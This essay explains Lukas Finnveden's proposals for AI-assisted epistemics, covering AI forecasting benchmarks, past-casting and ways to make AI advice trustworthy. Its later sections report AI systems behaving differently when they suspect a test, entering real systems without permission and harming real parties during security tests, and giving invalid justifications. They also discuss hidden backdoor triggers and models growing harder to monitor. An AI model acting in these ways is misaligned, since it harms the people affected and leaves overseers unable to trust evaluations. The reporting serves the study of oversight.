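# Lukas Finnveden's project ideas for AI-assisted epistemics and strategy

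## What Finnveden proposed in 2024 and why he wanted work to start early

Among people who study the effects of AI, "epistemics" means how a person or a society forms, checks and spreads beliefs. In January 2024, Lukas Finnveden published a list of projects that researchers, companies and governments could take on to address AI's effect on epistemics. He expected AI to play a large part in what people come to believe, and thought it could leave them much better or much worse informed than they are now.

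Finnveden is a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and previously worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his Forethought profile. His list of epistemics projects is part of the series *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), hosted by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Transformative AI here means AI that can do almost all the economically relevant tasks that people do, and the series considers the case in which it arrives within about ten years. The series deliberately leaves out alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It has an introduction and four lists, which cover governance during explosive technological growth, epistemics, the sentience and rights of digital minds, and, in the last list, both backup plans for misaligned AI and ways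 of making AI cooperative. Finnveden writes that few of the ideas are his own, and he thanks Carl Shulman for many of those on epistemics. The two had earlier written together about how advanced AI could lock in a society's values.

Finnveden has returned to the subject twice. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), he set out more exactly what the work should achieve and which projects would last. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from Forethought, he and Owen Cotton-Barratt consider what changes once AI does much of the work of building tools for epistemics. Forethought's page on Cotton-Barratt dates that piece to 1 April 2026.

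### Gains and dangers

In *Project ideas: Epistemics*, Finnveden expects three gains from AI. One is investigators whose motives people can trust. People who look into a contested question often have a stake in the answer, and outsiders can rarely tell how much it has biased the result. Finnveden thinks people could become far more confident that an AI is motivated to find the truth and report it honestly than they usually can be about a human, though in some cases only after significant progress on alignment. They could then give it difficult investigations. Another gain is cheap labour. Societies can, to some extent, agree when the evidence is overwhelming, and if careful investigation cost very little, AI could assemble evidence that strong on much harder questions.

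A developer can also, at least in principle, train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it what happened next, an experiment that can't be done with a historian who already knows. Researchers could vary the model's architecture, its training curriculum, its heuristics for step-by-step reasoning, or the rules for debates between several AIs, and keep whatever produces correct answers. Finnveden suggests doing most of this on tasks with plentiful data, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then applying what works to forecasting, where a model might, for instance, have to predict the events of 2030 from data that ends in 2020.

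This gain supports the other two. Finnveden takes consistently correct answers to unseen questions as a sign that a system reports honestly and investigates well. The inference seems sound for questions that resemble the ones in the test. It is weaker where nobody can score the answers, and weaker still for an AI that behaves well only until the stakes are high enough, a possibility he raises in a footnote.

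The dangers he lists are AI that persuades better than any human, personal assistants that shield their owners from arguments against what they already believe, and the loss of a pressure that has so far favoured true beliefs. Until now, people who wanted influence have needed to be right about the world, at least to some degree. A trading firm with a false picture of demand, for example, loses money. Once AI is good enough for people to hand over all their decisions, the firm's owner can hold false beliefs without losing money, as long as the AI's picture is accurate. Those beliefs still have consequences, because the owner chooses what to use the AI for.

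Finnveden doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure ever was. He points out that religions have spread while teaching many false things, and that some of them gave their followers a competitive advantage, but he finds it hard to rule out that the pressure mattered.

### The case for hurry

Very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power by force. If one does so anyway, Finnveden reasons, the most likely explanation is that somebody who could have prevented it underestimated the risk. Good analysis can correct that mistake, so excellent advice on how likely misalignment is would reduce the danger substantially if decision-makers trusted it. AI could also help to design treaties and monitoring systems. Finnveden wanted work to start early because all of this has to be ready before the decisions are made.

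In August 2024 Finnveden roughly estimated the effect. According to Forethought's essay, most takeover risk comes from "unforced errors", and his own probability of takeover "would more than halve" if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. (Beliefs are well calibrated when, for example, things that someone gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.) This is a personal estimate, not based on a model or data. It also assumes that people will have such beliefs. A project to improve AI advice would reduce the risk only to the extent that it improved people's beliefs, and the reduction could be small.

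Well-informed people may also choose to do dangerous things, as Finnveden discusses in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version of *What's important in AI for epistemics*. Rivals in an AI race may feel that the gap between winning and losing is as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover. For example, winning might be worth 2 to each of them, losing 1 and takeover 0. If racing carries a 20% chance of takeover and otherwise an even chance of victory, it is worth 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. Stopping alone, and so losing, is worth at most 1. Stopping together and settling the contest safely is worth 1.5 at even odds, but each side needs to know that the other will stop too. Finnveden expects states to halt races within their own borders once they see a significant risk, and is "decently optimistic" that an international race would end if everyone involved put the probability of takeover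 at 20% or more. On these illustrative numbers, accurate beliefs give both sides a reason to negotiate, but the two sides could still fail to agree.

Anyone who fears misaligned AI also has reason to distrust what AI tells them about misalignment. Finnveden answers that AI advice could be useful while serious risk remains. Developers might have aligned systems at one level of capability and still worry about the next, or they might be able to rely on AI for questions where they can spot-check the answers. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* goes further, suggesting that strategically competent AIs might conclude that they are not good enough at alignment to improve themselves safely, and help people arrange a pause. Both ideas depend on a period, of unknown length, when AI is capable enough to give such advice and safe enough for the advice to be worth hearing.

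Finnveden also argues that bad epistemics may not correct themselves. People with poor judgement have to use that same judgement to choose better methods, and they may pick whichever method lets them keep their views. In his August footnotes he describes two effects that reinforce each other. Murky questions lead honest people into mistakes, and they also make it easier for people to believe what they prefer. He thinks most people fall somewhere between ignoring evidence and being skilled at finding the truth when it is unclear, so clearer methods would help them. He worries more about ethics, because it has little objective standard to check against, and someone who has reasoned their way to a bad position may no longer recognise it as bad.

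Finnveden rates these arguments as less solid than the ones about importance, and that seems right. He points out that political and self-serving incentives already keep societies less well informed than their technology would allow. This shows that errors can last, but not that AI would make them permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI for epistemics* (2026) that feedback loops could make epistemics much better or much worse than at any time in history. Finnveden gives two further reasons to start early, both related to trust: reputations grow slowly, and it helps to agree on a method before anyone knows its verdicts.

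### Why not leave it to later AI?

Finnveden considers an argument for waiting to work on questions such as digital minds or international treaties, which he calls one of the best against working on them today. If AI is going to become a superb researcher, people could let it work out what to do. He replies that nobody knows whether AI's ability to analyse a problem will arrive before or after the capabilities that cause the problem. There is some reason to expect it after, because current AI methods depend heavily on quick and plentiful feedback. Engineers who build a frightening new technology find out fairly quickly whether it works, while people who write a policy for handling it may wait years to learn whether the policy was any good. In August he wrote that sufficiently capable AI should eventually make good analysis easy, with some caveats about alignment, but he worried that a delay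 could be harmful if it led to mistakes around the time transformative AI first appears.

Forethought researchers have since developed the objection in *Which questions can't we punt*. They argue that AI will eventually raise humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, and their rough guess is that this will happen in five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15. Work done today on a question that can wait until then could be worth orders of magnitude less than work on one that can't. So they would postpone much of the research on space governance, AI welfare and making deals with advanced AI agents, while doing a quick first analysis as insurance.

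A commenter on the essay tested this with simple numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later AI does more than a hundred times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that it adds almost nothing. Work done now then keeps about half its value. If the chance of later help is 90%, it keeps about a tenth. If the value of an extra hour falls in proportion to the hours already spent, the best plan gives these questions half, or a tenth, of the total effort they would otherwise deserve, which is much milder than a rule against working on them. The commenter also found it hard to be more than 90% confident of timely help, because outsiders may lack access to the best tools, people may need the analysis early so that they can get used to it, and AI may master engineering well before philosophy. Someone replied in defence of the essay that tools for strategic thinking are an obvious thing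 to build, and that there is enough demand for them that work on them will probably be under way before the most radical changes.

The two sides differ mainly over what happens by default. The record up to spring 2026 gives Finnveden's worry some support. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt write that model quality had been the main constraint on epistemic tools two years earlier, but by spring 2026 existing models could probably have run many useful tools that nobody had built. They also expect automated research to let anyone with enough computing power build strong versions quickly, which would shorten the delay but not guarantee that it ends in time.

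The objection is weaker against the epistemics list than against the lists alongside it, because a plan to leave hard questions to future AI depends on that AI giving good answers. *Which questions can't we punt* exempts work that speeds up or improves the help AI will give, and it includes society's capacity to make sense of the world among the early priorities.

### Which abilities to speed up

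This leads Finnveden to differential technology development, which means speeding up helpful capabilities relative to dangerous ones. For him, the helpful capabilities are those that let people answer especially important questions correctly. The dangerous ones include inventing risky technologies and accelerating AI research itself. He offers two distinctions for telling them apart.

The January list separates latent capabilities from elicitation. A latent capability is something a model could do, whether or not its users can get it to do so. Elicitation is getting a model to use its existing abilities for the user's purpose. Finnveden's August essay gives the example of an AI that has learned to predict the stock market. It may have developed powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer sees only projected share prices. Finnveden prefers work on elicitation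 because a misaligned model could probably use its latent capabilities in a takeover attempt whether or not people had access to them. Better elicitation lets people see what a model can do and use those abilities to supervise AI and get advice on its risks.

Finnveden admits in a footnote that better elicitation could also speed up AI research, and so produce models with larger latent capabilities. He accepted this risk in 2024 because he saw the effect as indirect, and because he thought developers could probably build dangerous models anyway by scaling up and tinkering with existing ones. The first reason is weaker now. By spring 2026 he and Cotton-Barratt were describing AI as increasingly driving research and software development, which makes the effect of better elicitation on model capabilities much more direct. The footnote's advice therefore matters more. He recommends working on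 useful and neglected abilities such as forecasting, and avoiding coding and other abilities that are harmful or that companies already have strong reasons to improve.

Training a model to forecast or analyse strategy partly draws out what it already knows and partly makes it more capable, so developers can't neatly improve elicitation alone. Finnveden expects that, on net, such training would leave models with somewhat fewer abilities that people can't draw out, but he says he isn't fully confident.

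His other distinction, from August, is between understanding the world and building technology. Forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy count as understanding; coding, AI research, biological research and robotics count as building. He gives four differences that might let people advance one without the other:

- Building usually has better empirical feedback.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make for it, and more useful.
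- Its problems are more specialised and modular, whereas understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields.
- It is less political, so bias does less harm.

He thinks feedback and mathematics matter most. With good feedback, a researcher can try plausible ideas until one works, or train an opaque neural network on the problem. Without it, people have to rely on imprecise reasoning and on intuitions formed from few cases. These have to be good enough to trust, not just good enough to suggest something worth trying.

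Finnveden grants exceptions to all four differences, and forecasting is an awkward one. It is his central example of understanding, yet short-range forecasts can be scored against a known correct answer. *AI for AI for Epistemics* puts forecasting accuracy among the easier things to evaluate and conceptual clarification among the hard ones. If feedback determines what AI learns first, forecasting may improve before philosophy, although Finnveden counts both as understanding rather than building. The distinction is also imperfect, since a model that can predict which experiments will succeed is useful to an AI laboratory. Finnveden only suspects that favouring understanding over building is good.

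Starting early also risks wasted effort. In his August essay, Finnveden acknowledges that much of the work that improves AI's epistemic abilities in the short run won't matter after a couple of years. Some of it relies on human expertise and will be overtaken by general methods that use more computing power, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Companies will redo some of it with far more money. He therefore favours projects that benefit from additional computing power and that industry has little reason to fund. One of his leading examples is having AI write forecasting questions in bulk and later check the answers.

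## Training AI to forecast, and carrying the methods over to strategy and philosophy

Forecasting suits this kind of work because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In Forethought's August 2024 essay, "past-casting" means having an AI forecast past events it has no information about. Finnveden hopes the methods that produce the best forecasts will also help with questions whose answers can't be checked, including many in philosophy.

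A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a model that has seen nothing written after 2023 answers four questions about 2024 twice, once by starting from how often similar events happen (the base rate) and once by reasoning from the closest historical analogy.

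| Question | Outcome | Base-rate forecast | Squared error | Analogy forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | didn't happen | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| C | didn't happen | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| D | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.095 | | 0.168 |

The analogy method was closer on three of the four questions but had the worse average, because it was confidently wrong about C. If C had happened, the averages would have been 0.195 for base rates and 0.018 for analogies, and the researcher would have kept the analogy method. Four questions are far too few, which is one reason Finnveden wants AI to write and resolve questions in bulk. A researcher who tries fifty methods on the same questions may also pick the luckiest one, so the winner needs another test on new questions.

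### Keeping the future out of the test

The easiest way to past-cast is to take a model whose training data stops at a known date and ask it about events since then. This provides only a short period of history outside its training data. The model also needs news articles, and old ones can reveal the answer if their publishers updated them after the event. To reduce this risk, Halawi and colleagues' 2024 forecasting system, which Forethought's essay cites, used only a few websites with dependable dates. This excluded most of the web.

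Finnveden also suggests dating a page by looking for it in older copies of the web, reading its metadata, or asking an AI to guess. Researchers could check these methods against each other. Mistaking old text for new does little harm, since the model just has less to read, but mistaking new text for old can leak the answer. Finnveden thinks even this may be harmless when the text is very hard to recognise as new, because it then probably reveals little about recent events. That seems right for text in general, but it is less reassuring for a page that a search engine picked out because it bears on the question.

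A more ambitious plan is to change pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text, normally in shuffled order. If developers sorted the text by date, the model would always be predicting text from later than what it had already seen. Finnveden also suggests adding explicit forecasting questions along the way and scoring the answers. Copies of the model saved at different points would know history up to different dates.

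In 2024, it was unclear whether training a model on text in chronological order would damage it. It might even help, since a model that always sees new material can't rely as much on memory. The order is harder to keep if developers want to go through the data several times, because the model should learn the old text fully before it sees the new, but repeats work best when they are far apart. Developers have to choose the order before an expensive training run begins, so Finnveden wanted small trials early.

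Tests over a century or more would need a model with no knowledge of the past hundred years. There may not be enough old text to train a capable one, and if modern AI writes more, that text may include knowledge of the present. In Forethought's 2026 essay, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt still listed models with strict historical cutoffs as an investment that could greatly improve the science of forecasting.

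### From tomorrow's newspaper to the next decade

Finnveden expects training methods to vary with how far ahead the AI is forecasting. Training data for forecasting tomorrow's news is almost unlimited, because some AIs can write questions about the next day's paper, others can forecast the answers, and others can read the paper and grade the forecasts. With so many examples, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can teach the AI rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

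There are too few examples of forecasts one to twelve months ahead for that. Researchers would instead tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and see which ways work. They could then train models on the reasoning that led to good forecasts. These longer-range forecasters could also consult the short-range ones, which would have a long track record by then.

Answers to questions more than a year out come too late to train on, so developers have to rely on people's judgement of the reasoning. They can use medium-range questions to test which arguments, and which ways of working with AI, tend to produce accurate forecasts. Finnveden wants these tests to yield lessons that people can understand, such as that analogies usually mislead on some type of question, because people can apply those lessons to forecasts about 2040. They would have no reason to expect a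 100,000-word prompt that happens to score well to keep working that far out. The tests could also include trials in which testers make the AI's advice as subtly misleading as they can, to see whether people notice.

The scheme assumes that methods that work for six-month forecasts also work for ten-year forecasts. Testing this directly would require a model whose training data ends many years in the past, so the tedious work of dating text matters most for long-range forecasts, which are the hardest to check otherwise.

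### How good AI forecasters have become

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

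Some of the questions come from data series such as share prices, where looking up base rates gives AI an advantage. The rest come from prediction platforms and more often need judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on these platform questions. The institute warns that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

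Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to more than the date. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work to clients, but its objections are specific. The people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and updated little. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, closely resemble the data questions. AI systems may also be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

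Copying market prices is a serious problem for Finnveden's purposes because few strategic questions have a market. A system that only repeats them would be least useful where people most need help. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and sometimes reported relying on market figures. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. But moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 on a single question, and a short run of interest-rate meetings is too little evidence to show who forecasts better in general.

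Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids a stale baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions each season. Metaculus reported that in the second quarter of 2025, its ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question (p = 0.00001). In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the professionals' lead was 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. That interval doesn't overlap with the one for 2025, so the drop in their lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a summer lead of 0.26 points (p = 0.935), which is no evidence of a real difference.

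Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, much worse than a team of the top ten bots. But the 2026 results made Good Judgment's remark in July that Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin out of date. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville thought they were close.

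### What is still worth funding

Writing and resolving questions automatically does well on Finnveden's test of whether a project gains from more computing power, because more power directly produces more training questions. Hand-built forecasting procedures do worse on this test. In an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, Metaculus found that scaffolding (the prompts and code around a model) makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. The advantage may not last long, however. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the writer Scott Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

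Finnveden's other test is whether industry will do the work anyway, and making AI more accurate on ordinary forecasting questions now seems to do poorly on that test. Startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts, and xAI and Google DeepMind enter ForecastBench. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt accept that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting, so they recommend work on data instead.

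Finnveden thinks a project that fails these tests can still have some value, because it trains people who can improve the next generation of models faster and can show AI companies and governments early what such tools will be able to do. He also wants forecasting teams inside AI companies, partly because outsiders may fall behind once the companies keep much better models to themselves.

### Forecasts for decisions

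Finnveden wrote in January 2024 that conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event or decision occurs, would be even more helpful than ordinary ones when people can affect the condition, such as by choosing a policy. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still rank AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

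Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. For example, suppose that in half of 1,000 possible futures, an accident makes governments nervous about a new technology. They sign a treaty in 400 of those 500 futures, but in only 100 of the other 500. The treaty lowers the risk of a later disaster from 30% to 20% after an accident, and from 10% to 5% otherwise. Disaster then follows in 85 of the 500 futures with a treaty, or 17%, and in 70 of the 500 without one, or 14%. The treaty looks harmful because governments mostly sign it after an accident, when the risk is already higher. Signing it in every future rather than in none would lower the overall risk from 20% to 12.5%.

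A causal forecast is meant to make this last comparison. One way to do so, Alexander explains, is to have an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people to forecast but feasible, if somewhat expensive, with AI. The method still fails if the AI leaves out a circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

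The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts because a game, unlike history, can be rerun with one thing changed. Researchers load a saved game, change a single decision and play on, as often as they like. This gives them actual outcomes to score the forecasts against. Freeciv is much simpler than the world, so the gap in accuracy between ordinary and causal forecasts may carry over, rather than the accuracy itself.

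AI progress is another weak spot, and it matters more than most because Finnveden mainly wants advice on the risks of advanced AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a series of misses in the same direction suggests bias. Some experts disagree that AI is a special case.

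### Judging research

Strategic analysis often means judging which plan is more promising, usually with no known answer to check against. Research proposals are a useful intermediate case, because later papers or experienced researchers can provide a rough answer.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies past-casting to research. It gave six language models the literature of four fields as of 2025, then compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what those fields published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. A match doesn't show that an idea is right, and the comparison penalizes original ideas because they have no human counterpart. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to such unmatched ideas, which suggests that most of them weren't overlooked opportunities.

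*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly small model that learned to write proposals resembling later research. Judges with reviewing experience compared 60 of its proposals with ones based on published papers, and the model won 25, lost 25 and tied 10. They also preferred its proposals to those produced by prompting alone. This is encouraging for Finnveden's plan, because training on a computer-calculated score improved something only people can judge. The even result against the paper-based proposals is harder to interpret, because the three judges of each pair all agreed in only 5–12% of cases.

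In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can tell better AI safety proposals from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were strong and consistent. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points on 92 pairs, so 60% is only slightly better than chance.

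Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure, since the experts may share a mistake. Even so, AI did barely better than chance on this measure in a summer by which it had roughly caught up with professional forecasters. The comparison is loose, because the top AI forecasters are specialised systems and the models in TASTE are general ones. But it still counts against the idea that good judgement about research comes automatically with good forecasting.

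In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), difficulty depended more on how the questions were built than on whether they concerned research or engineering. The paper tested 14 models on choices that arise during long tasks. The models averaged about 51% on both sets of research questions, but 58% on one set of engineering questions and 36% on the other.

### Where nobody has the answers

Finnveden argues that forecasting methods can transfer to other fields because some reasoning habits are good everywhere. If an AI learns to spot arguments that sound equally convincing for true and false conclusions, its warnings should help in philosophy too. Transfer is plausible for checking facts, noticing contradictions or making vague claims precise. It is less plausible for base rates, which require a supply of similar events, and there is no count of past cases in which a digital mind turned out to be conscious.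 Researchers can partly test transfer by developing a method on, say, economic questions and scoring it on questions about wars, but they can't score how well it transfers to philosophy.

Automated research makes the problem more pressing. In Forethought's 2026 essay, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt argue that once automated research has made powerful tools quick to build, the main constraints will be computing power, people's willingness to use and trust a tool, and the difficulty of telling whether its answers are true. Developers can make many tools fairly useful without solving this last problem, because the underlying models already make sensible judgements. It becomes serious when they try to make a tool excellent and have no way to measure how good it is.

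Continuing to train a tool on a poor measure may lead to what the essay calls epistemic misalignment, in which the tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. Training that rewards the wrong thing can cause this even if the tool doesn't seek power. People who rely on analysis that seems excellent might then hand much of the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. A misaligned AI that does seek power could also deliberately mislead people where they can't check its answers.

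Conceptual research is the hardest case because, unlike a long-range forecast, it has no eventual outcome to check it against. A good conceptual clarification makes a problem easier to think about correctly, but a bad one can feel just as insightful, and people are poor at telling the two apart in the moment. If developers reward whatever users find helpful, they may train an AI to be persuasive.

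Scalable oversight is meant for such cases. It uses methods, often with AI help, that let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In other versions, an AI breaks its argument into small steps, and people check a sample of them. These methods make it safer to draw out what a model knows, because people can believe claims whose support they have checked and stay sceptical of the rest. Finnveden wants researchers to try them on messy political questions as well as technical ones, since judging what would follow from a US–China deal on AI is a different task from looking for a backdoor in computer code.

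One way to measure progress is "sandwiching", in which non-experts use an AI to answer a question that experts can answer, and researchers check whether it helps them do as well as the experts. The labels in TASTE could be used for such a trial, but the trial wouldn't show what happens on questions that experts can't answer.

AI could do some of the judging, but errors in the first judge may grow as each system helps to train the next. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt say they have no clear picture of the solution. They suggest studying how current tools fail and looking for forms of self-play, in which an AI generates its own training challenges. There should be good reason to think that the self-play leads towards the truth. They also suggest collecting people's judgements about wise decisions and recording how researchers talk through problems. Faster AI may do little to speed up this work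 later.

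## Getting good AI advice used and trusted no more than it deserves

Even accurate AI advice does no good if people ignore it, but trusting all of it would do harm because some of it is bad. Carl Shulman gave an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI asks ChatGPT, which OpenAI made, and it recommends a rule that is very favourable to the company. The rule may be the best one available, but the person has good reason to doubt it and no easy way to check.

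Reputations take years to build, so Finnveden thinks an institution meant to be trusted many years from now may need to start immediately. The first institution to fill a niche may also have a lasting advantage over later competitors. Another reason to start early is that people may accept a method more readily behind what he calls a veil of ignorance, before they know which side of a dispute it will favour. At that point, anyone who really believes their own view should expect a sound method to confirm it.

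Suppose two parties disagree about whether a rent cap would reduce house building. Each is 80% sure it's right, and both accept that an AI method answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. Each then sees a 74% chance (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) that the method's answer will support its view, so both have a reason to agree to use it. The answer will go against one of them. If that party still accepts the 90% figure, its confidence in its own view should fall from 80% to about 31%.

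The losing party may decide instead that someone rigged the method, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose it had thought there was a 10% chance that the method would rule against it whatever the truth. The verdict should raise that suspicion to about 30% and leave the party 46% sure of its original view. If careful inspection had cut the initial suspicion to 1%, the verdict would leave it 33% sure. An agreement made in advance is therefore more useful if both sides have also been able to inspect the method.

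It is uncertain whether people would keep such an agreement. Shulman doubts that many would buy an AI that openly promised to lie to them. But he points out that audiences often prefer news that affirms their prejudices, and that people could make excuses for why an honest AI is wrong about the one subject they cherish. On the other hand, a politician who rejects advice that everyone has seen looks worse if things then go badly.

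Institutions can also commit in advance to accepting a result. Shulman describes Registered Reports, in which a scientific journal accepts a study based on its plan and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. These studies seem to replicate about as often as their statistics imply, whereas perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. But a journal loses little by printing an unwelcome result, much less than a party loses by giving up a policy. Finnveden claims only that going on the record might make people more inclined to trust AI later.

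### Giving outsiders something to check

An AI could attach a long justification to each answer. Finnveden reasons that if the argument is solid enough, it matters less why the AI wrote it. Outsiders who check the argument learn whether it holds up, but not what the AI left out. They also have limited time, so they may check only a sample of the claims. If a report contains 1,000 factual claims and 20 are false, a reader who checks 100 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false and the conclusion depends on it, the chance of finding it is 10%.

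Shulman would also test the rules of argument by training an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. One rule might be to reason the same way when the political sides are swapped. If the AI fails to deceive people, the rules should also stop people who use AI for propaganda. He wants the rules to be few and simple so that nobody can hide their preferred answers in them. He cites an early Redwood Research experiment in which GPT-4 tried to insert backdoors into code and the researchers made partial progress in keeping them out. Political arguments are probably harder, because nobody can test them by running them like code.

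Developers can also disclose how they trained a model, so that outsiders can look for sources of bias. The training data is often the most revealing thing to release, but it's commercially valuable and far too large to read. A constitution, a short set of written principles that guides part of the training, is much easier to publish and criticise. It shows outsiders what the developer wanted, but not whether the training achieved it.

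In its constitution, for example, Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model thought it was being tested and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed.

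People may also doubt a company's account of its training. Auditors can compare the account with the company's records, and good whistleblower policies let employees report what the records leave out. But auditors depend on the company to find the right records, and they can't easily ask for ones it has overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models getting into real systems without permission during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic found them only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator.

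Auditors and whistleblowers also can't report problems that nobody has noticed. Shulman warns that a model may behave normally until it receives a secret code word, and then start working for someone else. Finding such a trigger would show an inspector that the model can't be trusted, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can.

An organisation with enough expertise can repeat a developer's key experiments, or even a whole training run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came close to this after its own tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's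 behaviour*, 2026), so the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic's investigation alone. In the reruns, Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that a model may offer a bad justification for something it would do anyway.

Repeating the experiment showed what the model did more clearly than why it did it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected a test. When models suspect a test, its results are a weaker guide to how they behave in real use. Monitoring models while they work may not make up for this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming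 harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening.

Few organisations can check a model this way. Shulman thinks the hardest case is a country that is behind in AI and negotiating with the leader. It can't assess the leader's model without access to it, and the leader won't want to hand over the source of its bargaining power. Most voters couldn't make sense of a model even with access. They have to rely on its track record or on people they trust, so Shulman wants each political faction to have people it trusts involved in building or auditing the models. Members of both parties already supervise American elections for a similar reason.

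In Forethought's August 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would be most persuasive when an AI's answer went against the politics of the group that trained it. It would be weaker evidence if all the models had learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

### Proposed institutions and what people have tried

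Finnveden would like a research group modelled on GiveWell, which many people trust on charities because it explains its reasoning in enough detail for others to check. With AI doing much of the work, such a group could cover far more subjects. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (2026), Sourbut and Jacobson announced a related Future of Life Foundation competition, with about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases. Its test cases are the origins of COVID-19, the risk that the Large Hadron Collider creates black holes, and the health effects of eggs. The organisers want analyses that other people can reuse and refine. The competition could produce good methods, but the kind of trust GiveWell has comes from publishing for years under one name.

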